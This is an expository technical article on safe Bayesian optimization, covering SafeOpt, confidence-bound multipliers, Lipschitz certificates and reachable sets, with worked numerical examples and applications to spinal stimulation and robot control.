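# Optimistic exploration inside an expanding certified safe region

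## The problem and the ideas it rests on

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error when some trials would do unacceptable harm. One family of algorithms handles it by keeping a set of settings that it can certify as safe with high probability, trying only those, and using the results to certify more. The set usually starts with a few settings that an expert already trusts and grows outward from them. Most of the theory comes from Bayesian optimization, a technique for finding the best setting of a process in few trials. It uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose which setting to try next. Researchers have used the safe version to tune the controllers of flying robots and to choose electrical stimulation for people with spinal cord injuries.

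In the spinal case, a therapist chooses which electrodes in an array over the patient's spinal cord act as cathodes and which as anodes, looking for the configuration that best activates the leg muscles. Bad configurations are often painful and can set the rehabilitation back, so the therapist cannot try them all. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) built a test problem for this task from recordings of 351 stimulations in injured rats, covering 126 configurations. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) describes a clinical application to tetraplegic patients. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024), an algorithm chose 441 of 504 stimulations for a patient in a wheelchair, after 132 initial trials with settings usual in therapy and with therapists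 supervising throughout. Trial and error is also risky in brain stimulation. In *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025) point out that slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure, and that sensitivity differs from patient to patient.

### Stating the task

Let $D$ be a finite set of options and $f(x)$ the true average response to option $x$. In round $t$ the learner picks an option $x_t$ and observes $y_t = f(x_t) + n_t$, where $n_t$ is noise. It has to find an option with $f$ as large as possible while respecting

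$$f(x_t) \ge h \quad \text{for every } t = 1, 2, \dots$$

The safety threshold $h$ applies to the underlying value $f(x_t)$, so a single noisy reading below $h$ is not in itself a violation. Because the learner gets only noisy readings, the algorithms can guarantee safety over the whole run only with high probability.

Here $f$ is both the function to maximize and the function that must stay above $h$. This protects only against harms that show up as low values of $f$, and in the rat data a weak muscle response serves as a proxy for a bad stimulation. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) uses separate functions for performance and safety, because an aggressive robot controller may track its target closely on average and still overshoot into an obstacle. Its method maximizes $f$ subject to $g_i(x) \ge 0$ for several safety functions $g_i$,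 one of which might be the smallest distance to the obstacle during a flight. The ideas below apply to that version with little change.

This task differs from ordinary constrained Bayesian optimization because the constraint must hold for every $t$. In *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014) gave the example of a company that wants a cookie with as few calories as possible that at least 95% of tasters still like. The company doesn't know beforehand which recipes will pass, and it finds out partly by baking some that fail. The algorithm scores a recipe by its expected improvement in calories times the probability that it meets the constraint, which makes a doubtful recipe less attractive without ruling it out. Only the final recipe has to satisfy the constraint with the required confidence. Gelbart and colleagues also considered a chemistry experiment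 in which some mixtures explode, and there they had the user supply the boundary as a known rule. Safe exploration is for cases where the boundary is unknown and crossing it is unacceptable.

### What the learner must have before it starts

Before the first trial, the learner has no data to tell it which options are safe. It therefore needs a seed set $S_0$ of options already known to be safe. Such options are often easy to find. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that in robotics, a simulation or an engineer's knowledge can often supply parameters that are safe but perform poorly. A clinic can start with the settings it already uses.

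A seed set alone leads nowhere, though. Suppose the learner has measured every seed option so often that it knows $f$ there perfectly. If $f$ could be any function at all, one function that fits the data puts the neighbouring option far above $h$ and another puts it far below. More measurements on the seed set will never tell the two apart, so a learner that insists on safety stays where it is forever. Some assumption has to tie the value at one option to the value at another, and the simplest is a limit on how fast $f$ can change:

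$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L \, d(x, x').$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two options and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant. If $f(x) = 5$, $h = 1$ and $L = 2$, then every option within distance 2 of $x$ is safe, even if it has not been tried. Setting $L$ too small can certify unsafe options as safe, while setting it too large stops the expansion early.

### From noisy measurements to an interval

The learner never knows $f(x)$ exactly, and in medicine the noise can be severe: Dastin-van Rijn and Widge cite a study in which brain stimulation shifted reaction times by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. So the learner needs an interval that contains $f(x)$ with high probability, and the usual tool for building one is a Gaussian process. This model treats the values of $f$ at all options as jointly Gaussian random variables. A kernel $k(x, x')$ specifies how strongly the values at two options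 go together, typically more strongly the closer they are. After $t$ measurements the model gives for every option a prediction $\mu_t(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_t(x)$:

$$\mu_t(x) = \mathbf{k}_t(x)^{\top} (\mathbf{K}_t + s^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1} \mathbf{y}_t,$$

$$\sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_t(x)^{\top} (\mathbf{K}_t + s^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1} \mathbf{k}_t(x).$$

The vector $\mathbf{y}_t$ holds the measurements, $s^2$ is the noise variance, $\mathbf{K}_t$ holds the kernel values between measured options, and $\mathbf{k}_t(x)$ holds the kernel values between $x$ and the measured options. The prediction is a weighted sum of the measurements. The standard deviation does not depend on $\mathbf{y}_t$, so with a fixed kernel the learner can calculate before a trial how much it will reduce the uncertainty.

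The lower and upper confidence bounds are then

$$\ell_t(x) = \mu_{t-1}(x) - b\,\sigma_{t-1}(x), \qquad u_t(x) = \mu_{t-1}(x) + b\,\sigma_{t-1}(x).$$

The confidence multiplier $b$ must be large enough that, with high probability, the true $f$ lies between the bounds at all options and in all rounds at once. How large that is depends on how complicated $f$ may be and how much the measurements can reveal about it.

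The usual measure of complexity is the norm of $f$ in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions built from the kernel. Such a function has the form $f = \sum_j \alpha_j k(x_j, \cdot)$, a sum of bumps centred on various options, and its squared norm is $\sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j k(x_i, x_j)$. A function that swings between high and low over a short distance needs large coefficients and has a large norm. The theory assumes that the norm of $f$ is at most some number $B$. This assumption does not make $f$ random. Berkenkamp and colleagues remark that an adversary could have chosen the function, as long as its norm stays within the bound, and that the Gaussian process then serves only to compute intervals. Sui and colleagues add that on a finite set of options, with a sufficiently rich kernel, every function has a finite norm. Some $B$ therefore always exists in that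 setting, but this does not tell us a valid value for it.

What the measurements can reveal has its own measure, which Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, brought into this kind of analysis. For a set $A$ of measured options with kernel matrix $\mathbf{K}_A$, the measurements carry

$$I(\mathbf{y}_A; f) = \tfrac{1}{2} \log \left| \mathbf{I} + s^{-2} \mathbf{K}_A \right|$$

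of information about $f$, and the information gain $\gamma_T$ is the largest value of this quantity over all choices of $T$ measurements. With unit prior variance and unit noise, one measurement gives about 0.35. Repeating it at the same option brings the total to 0.55, while a second measurement at an unrelated option brings it to 0.69. Returns diminish, and they diminish faster when the options resemble one another. For many common kernels $\gamma_T$ grows more slowly than $T$, and that slow growth is what lets the theory bound the number of trials.

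The learner needs a kernel as well as a Lipschitz constant. Srinivas and colleagues observe that guarantees based on Lipschitz continuity alone weaken rapidly as the number of tunable parameters grows, and that a kernel can express much finer degrees of smoothness.

### Optimism about what to learn, pessimism about what to allow

For ordinary optimization, Srinivas and colleagues analysed GP-UCB, a rule that always tries the option with the highest upper confidence bound. This approach is called optimism in the face of uncertainty. If the option is as good as it might be, the learner has found something valuable, and if not, the confidence interval shrinks and the learner looks elsewhere. But an option can have a high upper bound just because the learner knows little about it. Sui and colleagues ran the rule on recorded film ratings, with the average rating as the threshold, for a user who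 had given *Return of the Jedi* five stars. Its fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below the threshold. A poor film recommendation does little harm, but a similar mistake with electrodes could injure someone.

The way out is to use the two ends of the interval for different decisions. The learner may try a new option $x'$ only if some certified option $x$ satisfies

$$\ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h,$$

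which assumes the worst about $f(x)$ and then the worst about the change on the way to $x'$. In deciding what to measure, it may hope. A certified option $x$ is an expander if, for some $x'$ not yet certified,

$$u_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h,$$

so that a good enough result at $x$ might bring $x'$ in. In the same spirit, a certified option is a potential maximizer if its upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the certified set. The two displayed tests differ in a single letter. Misplaced hope in the second costs a trial at an option that was safe anyway, while misplaced hope in the first could hurt the patient.

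### The reachable set and the reachable optimum

How far could a learner of this kind ever get? Sui and colleagues answer with an operator on sets of options. Suppose that the learner could determine $f$ to within an error $\varepsilon$ everywhere in a set $S$. The one-step reachability operator adds every option that it could then certify:

$$R_\varepsilon(S) = S \cup \{\, x' \in D : \text{some } x \in S \text{ has } f(x) - \varepsilon - L\,d(x,x') \ge h \,\}.$$

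The learner could now measure the new options as well, and these might certify others, so one applies the operator again and again. On a finite $D$ the process stops growing after finitely many steps. The result, $\bar{R}_\varepsilon(S_0)$, is the reachable set, and the best value in it is the reachable optimum:

$$f^*_\varepsilon = \max_{x \in \bar{R}_\varepsilon(S_0)} f(x).$$

In a small invented example, eight options lie in a row, one unit apart, with $h = 1$, $L = 2$, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and option 0 as the seed. An option with value $f(x)$ can certify others up to a distance of $(f(x) - \varepsilon - h)/L$.

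| Option | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 4 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Certifies up to distance | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.15 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 1.15 | 2.15 | 2.9 |
| Joins at step | seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | never | never | never | never |

All eight options are safe, and the best is option 7. But the expansion stops at option 3, because its value is too close to the threshold to certify an option one unit further away. The best value the learner can reach is therefore 5, at option 1. More accurate measurements would not help, since the outcome is the same with $\varepsilon = 0$. $L$ is also no larger than it needs to be, because this function does change by 2 between some neighbours. The learner is right to stop, because another function could agree with this one on options 0 to 3, obey the same $L$, and drop below the threshold to 0.5 at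 option 4.

This is why the benchmark is the reachable optimum rather than the global optimum. Judging a safe algorithm against option 7 would require it to run a trial that, given everything it could know, might be harmful. The learner also cannot compute the benchmark, because the operator uses the true $f$. The benchmark is for use in proofs, and a learner in the middle of a run cannot determine how much of the reachable set remains.

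The reachable set also depends on what the learner may assume. With several safety functions, Berkenkamp and colleagues admit an option only if it passes the test for each function, but the evidence for each test may come from a different certified option. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) drops the Lipschitz constant and defines reachability through the Gaussian process alone. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) keeps the operator but replaces $L\,d(x,x')$ with the RKHS norm times a distance derived from the kernel. Guarantees of finding the reachable optimum may therefore refer to different sets in different papers.

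### Where the approach came from

An early line of work dealt with systems that can break. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, studied problems in which each action moves the system to a new state. They objected that exploration methods usually assume ergodicity, meaning that the learner can get from any state to any other, which is false for a helicopter that can crash. They allowed only policies from which the learner could return to its starting state with a user-set probability. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard in general, so they solved a stricter but tractable version. On simulated Martian terrain, an explorer required to have a 98% chance of return reduced the uncertainty of its map by more than twice as much as an unrestricted one, which soon got stuck in a crater.

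In *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues (2015) wanted to build accurate models of industrial machines, such as combustion engines and gas turbines, from measurements that didn't drive them into critical regions. They used a Gaussian process to classify regions as safe or unsafe, with an upper bound on the probability of failure. They aimed to learn the function rather than find its optimum. In the same year, Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that does search for the optimum. They simplified the setting of Moldovan and Abbeel by assuming that a trial doesn't affect which trials are possible next, and they gained a proof of convergence that the earlier work lacked. A year later, *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combined the two lines of work for a simulated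 rover on an unknown map, which has to certify that the ground ahead is safe and keep a way back.

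## Setting the confidence bounds that certify an option as safe

If a lower confidence bound is too high, the learner may try something harmful, but if it is too low, the certified safe set stays small and grows slowly. The bound is hard to set because it depends on numbers, such as the confidence multiplier $b$, that nobody can simply look up.

### Two certificates

To certify an option $x'$ that it has never tried, the learner can use the Lipschitz test from the previous section, $\ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$ for some certified option $x$. Or it can use the Gaussian process's own lower bound at the new option:

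$$\ell_t(x') \ge h.$$

We call these the Lipschitz certificate and the model certificate. SafeOpt uses the Lipschitz certificate. Sui and colleagues pointed out that it could also use the model certificate alone, or accept any option that passes either test, which makes it less sensitive to the choice of $L$. Berkenkamp and colleagues developed the version without $L$, which became popular in robotics.

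The Lipschitz certificate needs a valid $L$ and a correct interval at $x$, where the learner may have measured many times. The model certificate needs a correct interval at $x'$, where the learner has never measured, so it depends entirely on the kernel. The kernel's length scale matters most, because it sets how far apart two options can be before their values are nearly unrelated. If the length scale is too long, the model's intervals are too narrow at options far from the measured ones.

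For an example, take the squared-exponential kernel $k(x,x') = e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$, which has length scale 1 and prior variance 1. Let the noise have a standard deviation of 0.1, let $h = 0$, and suppose the learner has one reading, $y = 1$ at $x = 0$. Writing $k$ for $e^{-x^2/2}$, the formulas for the prediction and the standard deviation become

$$\mu(x) = \frac{k}{1.01}, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = 1 - \frac{k^2}{1.01}.$$

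The model certificate holds wherever $\mu(x) \ge b\,\sigma(x)$, which is out to about $|x| = 0.46$ with $b = 2$ and about 0.31 with $b = 3$. The Lipschitz certificate starts from the lower bound at $x = 0$, which is 0.79 for $b = 2$. It then reaches $|x| = 0.79$ if $L = 1$ and 0.40 if $L = 2$, so either certificate can cover the larger region, depending on $L$.

A new reading can push a lower bound down. If the learner repeats the trial at $x = 0$ and reads 0.8, the prediction falls, and with $b = 2$ the model certificate reaches only 0.42, even though the learner now knows more. SafeOpt avoids this by keeping, for each option, the intersection of all its intervals so far. If every interval contains the true value, the intersection does too, so the learner never has to withdraw a certificate. Lower bounds then never fall and upper bounds never rise, which the convergence proof uses. The drawback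 is that if one interval misses the true value, every later intersection misses it too.

### How large the multiplier has to be

The intervals have to hold jointly, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. A guarantee for one option picked in advance would not be enough, because the learner uses its readings to decide where to go next and often goes to the very edge of what the bounds allow. Sui and colleagues took their multiplier from Srinivas and colleagues:

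$$b^2 = 2B^2 + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta).$$

(They write $2B$ for the first term because their $B$ bounds the squared norm.) The result assumes bounded noise with mean zero. With $B = 1$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $t = 1$, the example gives a $b$ of about 260. The interval at $x = 0$, where the learner has just measured, would then extend 26 units on either side of the prediction.

Later bounds are much tighter. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, name one by Chowdhury and Gopalan from 2017 as the most common in analyses of such algorithms:

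$$b = B + r\sqrt{2\,(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta))}.$$

Here $r$ measures the size of the noise, and for Gaussian noise it is the standard deviation. The noise may be of any sub-Gaussian kind, which roughly means that large errors are no more common than under a Gaussian. But the formula still contains the worst-case information gain $\gamma$, which is hard to compute, and it requires the model to use a noise variance $s^2$ of at least 1. Fiedler and colleagues prefer a version, which they trace to a 2012 thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori, that replaces $\gamma$ with $I_t$, the information in the measurements the learner has actually made:

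$$b = B + \frac{r}{s}\sqrt{2\,(I_t + \ln(1/\delta))}.$$

In the example this gives $b = B + 3.7$. A function that equals 1 at $x = 0$ must have a norm of at least 1 under this kernel. With $B = 1$ the multiplier is 4.7, and the model certificate reaches 0.18. With $B = 10$ the multiplier is 13.7, and the lower bound at $x = 0$ drops below zero despite the reading of 1, so the learner would have to repeat the trial to confirm that its starting option is safe.

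Practitioners have therefore replaced the formulas with a constant. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no implementation of SafeOpt or related algorithms that did not. Berkenkamp and colleagues used $b = 2$, as did the 2016 work on the simulated rover, and other groups used 3 or 4.

The constant $b = 2$ gives a much weaker guarantee. If $f$ were a random draw from the Gaussian process, the true value at any one option in any one round would fall below its lower bound with a probability of 2.3%. Over 20 trials at the edge of the certified set, the risks could add up to roughly 45%. Even the 2.3% is unjustified in the theory of safe exploration, which treats $f$ as fixed and possibly unfavorable.

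### What the heuristics do in tests

Fiedler and colleagues measured how often $b = 2$ fails. They generated 100 functions of one variable with a norm of 10, and for each they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements. On average, a function left its interval at one or more inputs in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation was 3,882, so the failure rate varied greatly from function to function.

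An interval can be wrong at options the learner never tries, so they also ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each function with 20 trials per run. They gave the algorithm a Lipschitz constant 10% above the function's steepest slope. In the table, performance is the value of the option the algorithm finally judged best, as a share of the best possible value, with both measured from the threshold.

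| | $b = 2$ | Formula, $B = 2.5$ | Formula, $B = 10$ (true norm) | Formula, $B = 20$ | Lipschitz-only variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation, average | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs with a violation, worst function | 28.62% | 13.38% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs that never got started | 1.93% | 3.16% | 30.40% | 68.34% | 0.02% |
| Final performance | 88.75% | 88.76% | 82.45% | 76.69% | 90.90% |

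With $b = 2$, about one run in 25 included an unsafe trial, and for the worst function more than one in four did. Someone with a single robot has a single function and cannot know in advance whether it is one of the bad ones, so the average rate is not enough to judge their risk. The formula with the true norm removed the violations, but nearly a third of the runs failed to start exploring. Overstating the norm by a factor of two raised that to two thirds. Understating it by a factor of four brought the violations back, even though the user had asked for a failure probability of 1%.

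The formula is safe if $B$ is right, but Fiedler and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to choose it. Mathematicians can write the RKHS norm in many ways, and for any kernel they can approximate it from the function's exact values at finitely many options. But these approximations give lower limits on the norm, and safety needs an upper limit. They also require exact values, while the learner has only noisy readings. Knowing that a robot arm responds smoothly does not give the user a number for $B$, such as 10. Picking a very large $B$ does not solve the problem, because the algorithm may then fail to explore, and without a sense of the scale it is unclear what counts as very large. The function must also belong to the space of the chosen kernel, and it may not if the length scale is wrong.

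Tuning $b$ until the results look right, as one would elsewhere in machine learning, would require trials on the patient or the robot, and the safety requirement applies from the first trial.

### Certifying with a Lipschitz constant alone

The Lipschitz-only variant in the last column of the table, which Fiedler and colleagues call LoSBO, takes the Gaussian process out of the certificate. It assumes that the noise never exceeds a known size $E$, and after a trial at $x_t$ with reading $y_t$ it certifies every $x'$ with

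$$y_t - E - L\,d(x_t, x') \ge h.$$

The proof is that the true value at $x_t$ is at least $y_t - E$ and can fall by at most $L\,d(x_t,x')$ on the way to $x'$, so $f(x') \ge h$. If both assumptions hold, every trial is certain to be safe, not just safe with high probability. The Gaussian process still determines which certified option to try next, but a poor choice cannot cause harm, so the user may set $b$ freely and even change it during a run.

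An engineer can discuss both assumptions. $L$ measures how sensitive the system is to its settings, and *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests taking it from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Estimating it from trials on the real system does not solve the problem, because those trials would already have to be safe. The noise bound can also be hard to justify. Gaussian noise has no largest value, so no finite $E$ is strictly valid for it. And because the certificate uses single readings, the learner cannot average the noise away as a Gaussian process does. The Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a locally weighted average, also works from a Lipschitz constant but does average. Fiedler and colleagues note that a safe option close to the threshold can produce a reading below it and set off a false alarm, so they doubled $E$ in their tests to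 prevent this.

LoSBO did better than the formula with the true norm on both performance and getting started, partly because it used $b = 2$ to choose trials, which is too optimistic for these functions but harmless for that purpose. But there is no proof that LoSBO explores well. The argument that SafeOpt does so relies on the model being part of the certificate, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO can get stuck in pathological cases, though they saw none. The tests also gave every algorithm a nearly exact $L$, computed from the true function, so they did not measure how LoSBO performs with the $L$ that an engineer would guess.

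### Estimating the norm, the noise or the function

Other researchers have kept the model certificate and tried to estimate the quantities it needs from data. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, estimated the RKHS norm during the run and treated it as a local quantity, so that the learner could explore faster where the function is smooth. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, added statistical guarantees for the estimate and a proof that the resulting algorithm is safe. They used it to optimize control policies in physics simulators and on a real inverted pendulum, and report better performance, safety and scalability than earlier methods. The function must still belong to the space of the chosen kernel.

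The noise raises a separate problem, because the formulas for $b$ assume that very large errors are rare. Readings from radar or over a delayed network may break that assumption, and the noise may also depend on the setting under test. In December 2025, *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* replaced the assumption with simulation. In each round the algorithm draws a batch of artificial noise values and takes the largest, $\bar\epsilon_t$, as a bound on the real noise. The multiplier is then

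$$b = B + \frac{c_t}{s}\sqrt{\bar\epsilon_1^2 + \dots + \bar\epsilon_t^2},$$

where the factor $c_t$, which is below 1, comes from the kernel matrix. The batches are small. With one function to learn and the settings of the experiments, the rule calls for 71 noise values in the first round and 171 in the 200th.

This approach still requires the norm, and it also requires a noise distribution that can be sampled. Its guarantee has two levels, a confidence that covers the randomness of the simulated draws and a probability that the intervals hold under the real noise. The experiments set the confidence to 99.9% and the probability to 90%, which is low for a task in which no failure is acceptable.

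In a synthetic test with heavy-tailed noise that grew with the setting, the new intervals kept the learner safe, while the standard formula led to violations. But the standard formula was given a noise level of 0.00001, when the actual noise was thousands of times larger over most of the range, so the comparison shows the danger of a wrong noise level more than any special danger of heavy tails. The algorithm also tuned two parameters of a simulated Franka robot arm over 200 trials without a violation, with Gaussian noise and a norm that the experimenters simply set to 1. *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* (2025) offers a new error bound specifically for Gaussian noise.

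Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (April 2026) also dropped the norm in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*. They describe the unknown function as a sum of chosen basis functions with random coefficients. In each round the algorithm generates many such random functions and adjusts each to agree with the readings minus simulated noise. The highest and lowest values of these functions at an option form its interval, so there is no $b$ to choose. The algorithm certifies an option if the lowest value is above $h$. The basis functions may have jumps, which are hard to represent with common kernels.

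For a grid of 1,000 options, a standard rule required 21,338 functions, although only 41 of them touched the edge of the interval. A second procedure counts the functions that determine the interval and draws more only if necessary. It used 1,877 in all, including 674 in its final batch, and its intervals were tighter over most of the grid.

The guarantee requires the true function to behave like another draw from the same source as the random functions. The researchers leave for later how the method copes when it doesn't. The guarantee holds on average over plausible functions, and the researchers note that statistical estimates of the norm, as in *PACSBO*, have the same limitation. It also applies to each round separately, so at the 90% level used in the experiments, a run of 20 trials could contain two unsafe ones on average without contradicting the theorem. In the hardware test, the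 algorithm tuned two control gains of a Furuta pendulum, a pendulum balanced on the end of a rotating arm, in 20 trials. No trial exceeded the limits on the two angles, and the pendulum wobbled much less at the end.

### Correcting the interval after errors

All the methods so far try to have a correct interval before the trial. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2024) instead adjusted $b$ whenever a trial turned out to be unsafe, using a technique called online conformal prediction. Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, describe the rule and build on it. The algorithm keeps a running score $\Delta_t$ of excess violations:

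$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta\,(\text{err}_t - a),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after an unsafe trial and 0 otherwise, $\eta$ is a step size, and $a$ is the violation rate that the algorithm aims for. The score, cut off below 0 and above 1, determines the next multiplier:

$$b_{t+1} = F^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\Delta_{t+1} + 1}{2}\right),$$

with $F$ the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. At a score of 0 the multiplier is 0, and the learner trusts the prediction outright. A score of 0.5 gives $b = 0.67$, and 0.95 gives 1.96. At 1 the intervals become infinitely wide, and the learner has to fall back on options it knew to be safe.

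This needs neither a norm bound nor a correct kernel. The share of unsafe trials over the whole run stays below a limit $\alpha$ set by the user, whatever the function looks like. But the rule adjusts in response to failures that have already happened, so it suits only tasks that can tolerate a few failures and where the learner can detect them. It also needs long runs, because the target $a$ in the formula is positive only if the number of trials times $\alpha$ exceeds 1. A limit of 1% therefore requires more than 100 trials, while safe tuning of hardware often involves about 20. Avery and colleagues themselves warn that controlling the violation rate is not sufficient for most high-risk uses, such as medicine.

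One method defines safety relative to a baseline. A new drug, for example, may be acceptable only if patients do no worse on it than on the standard one, but nobody observes how the same patient would have done on the standard drug. The method estimates an upper limit for that missing outcome from earlier patients on the standard treatment and compares the new result with it. Because the limit can be wrong, the algorithm has to aim for fewer violations than the user allows. If the user allows 5% and the limit fails 1% of the time, the target drops to about 4%, or to about 1% with four such estimates. In tests with a chemical reaction simulator and with film ratings, violations stayed below the permitted rate, while ordinary Bayesian optimization far exceeded it. Most of the violations the algorithm counted were not real, because the estimated limit was cautious.

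### How a wrong bound shows itself

After choosing a bound, a user can still watch for signs that it is wrong, such as a reading far outside the confidence interval. In the example with $b = 2$, the interval at $x = 0.4$ runs from 0.12 to 1.70. A reading slightly below 0.12 could be noise, but a reading of $-0.2$ is more than three standard deviations of the noise below the interval, so the more likely explanation is that $b$ is too small or the length scale too long. By then the learner has probably already caused harm, since $-0.2$ is also below the threshold. Readings far above the upper bound reveal the same misfit without causing harm. If SafeOpt's intersection of intervals at some option becomes empty, at least one of those intervals must have been wrong, and the user should distrust every certificate that relied on the intersection.

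Bounds that are too wide take longer to detect. The certified set stops growing early, while readings keep landing close to the predictions. But a learner with perfect bounds also stops when it reaches the edge of the reachable set, so a standstill alone does not prove that $b$ or $L$ is too large. With LoSBO, the user may lower $b$ at that point and continue, because the certificate does not depend on $b$. Lowering $b$ in SafeOpt means tuning the safety mechanism on the live system, and the original guarantee no longer covers later trials.

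## Choosing the next experiment with SafeOpt

A valid confidence bound determines which options the learner may try, but the learner still has to choose one. Trying an option in the middle of the certified safe set may give no information about the set's edge, and an option at the edge may have little value. SafeOpt therefore considers only the certified options that could be the best or could help expand the safe set, and tries the one whose value is most uncertain.

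### The algorithm line by line

The user supplies the options $D$, a Gaussian process with its kernel, the Lipschitz constant $L$, the seed set $S_0$ and the safety threshold $h$. Before the first round, Sui and colleagues give every seed option the interval $[h, \infty)$, because the user has said it is safe, and every other option the whole real line. Without these intervals, the learner might start with a lower bound below $h$ at the seed and lose its only safe option. Each round $t$ has five steps.

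1. Update the intervals. The Gaussian process supplies a new confidence interval $Q_t(x)$ for every option, and the learner keeps only the part that agrees with all earlier intervals, $C_t(x) = C_{t-1}(x) \cap Q_t(x)$. In this section $\ell_t(x)$ and $u_t(x)$ are the ends of $C_t(x)$, and $w_t(x) = u_t(x) - \ell_t(x)$ is its width.
2. Compute the certified safe set:
$$S_t = \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \{\, x' \in D : \ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h \,\}.$$
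3. Find the expanders. For each certified $x$, count the uncertified options that a good result at $x$ might bring in, and keep every $x$ with a count above zero:
$$e_t(x) = \bigl|\{\, x' \in D \setminus S_t : u_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h \,\}\bigr|, \qquad G_t = \{\, x \in S_t : e_t(x) > 0 \,\}.$$
4. Find the potential maximizers:
$$M_t = \{\, x \in S_t : u_t(x) \ge \max_{x' \in S_t} \ell_t(x') \,\}.$$
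5. Try the option with the widest interval in either group, $x_t = \arg\max_{x \in G_t \cup M_t} w_t(x)$, and record the reading $y_t$.

The learner stops when the widest interval in $G_t \cup M_t$ is no wider than a chosen accuracy $\varepsilon$. It then recommends the certified option with the highest lower bound. The accuracy does not affect which trials the learner chooses, so the user can set it during the run.

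SafeOpt uses the upper bound only in steps 3 and 4, where it decides what is worth learning. Step 3 needs the upper bound because any option that passes the same test with the lower bound is already certified or will be in the next update, so using the lower bound there would leave almost no expanders. Only whether the count $e_t(x)$ is positive matters, so an expander that might open up one new option ranks equally with one that might open up a hundred. Later algorithms such as StageOpt and GoOSE use their expansion trials differently.

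Without a Lipschitz constant, step 3 needs another way to judge whether a trial could enlarge the certified region. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), the learner adds a hypothetical measurement at $x$, equal to the upper bound there, to the model. If this raises the lower bound of any uncertified option above $h$, $x$ is an expander. In the previous section's example, with one reading of 1 at $x = 0$ and $b = 2$, the model certificate reached $|x| = 0.46$. The upper bound at $x = 0.4$ is 1.70, and a hypothetical reading of 1.70 there would extend the certified region on that side to more than three times that distance from 0. This makes 0.4 worth a trial, but the learner doesn't certify any new options on the basis of the hypothetical reading.

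The public SafeOpt library implements a version adapted by Berkenkamp and colleagues and also includes the 2015 original, so two papers that report using SafeOpt may have run different algorithms.

### A run by hand

Five options, numbered 0 to 4, lie in a row one unit apart. Option 0 is the seed, $h = 0$ and $L = 1$. The options' true values, which are hidden from the learner, are 1.5, 1.3, 1.2, 2.1 and 3.0. The learner stops at $\varepsilon = 0.4$. The intervals below are invented, but every decision follows from the five steps.

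In round 1, only option 0 is available. Measuring it gives the interval $[1.2, 1.6]$, and since $1.2 - 1 = 0.2$ is above the threshold, option 1 joins the certified set. Option 2 is two units away and is not certified, because $1.2 - 2 = -0.8$ is below the threshold.

In round 2 the model's interval for option 1 is $[-0.4, 2.6]$. The lower bound is below the threshold, so the model certificate would have rejected option 1, but the measurement at option 0 certifies it as safe. Option 1 is also the only expander, because its upper bound gives $2.6 - 1 = 1.6$ at option 2, while option 0's gives only $1.6 - 2 = -0.4$. Both options are potential maximizers, but option 1's interval is 3.0 wide and option 0's is only 0.4 wide, so the learner tries option 1. Its new interval is $[1.1, 1.5]$, which certifies option 2 by a margin of 0.1.

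| Round | Certified | Expanders | Potential maximizers | Tried | Interval before | Interval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | [0, 2.4] | [1.2, 1.6] |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | [−0.4, 2.6] | [1.1, 1.5] |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 2 | [−0.5, 2.1] | [0.8, 1.3] |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 2 | [0.8, 1.3] | [1.05, 1.3] |
| 5 | 0 to 3 | 3 | 0 to 3 | 3 | [0.1, 3.1] | [1.9, 2.3] |
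| 6 | 0 to 4 | none | 3, 4 | 4 | [0.7, 3.9] | [2.8, 3.2] |
| 7 | 0 to 4 | none | 4 | stop | | |

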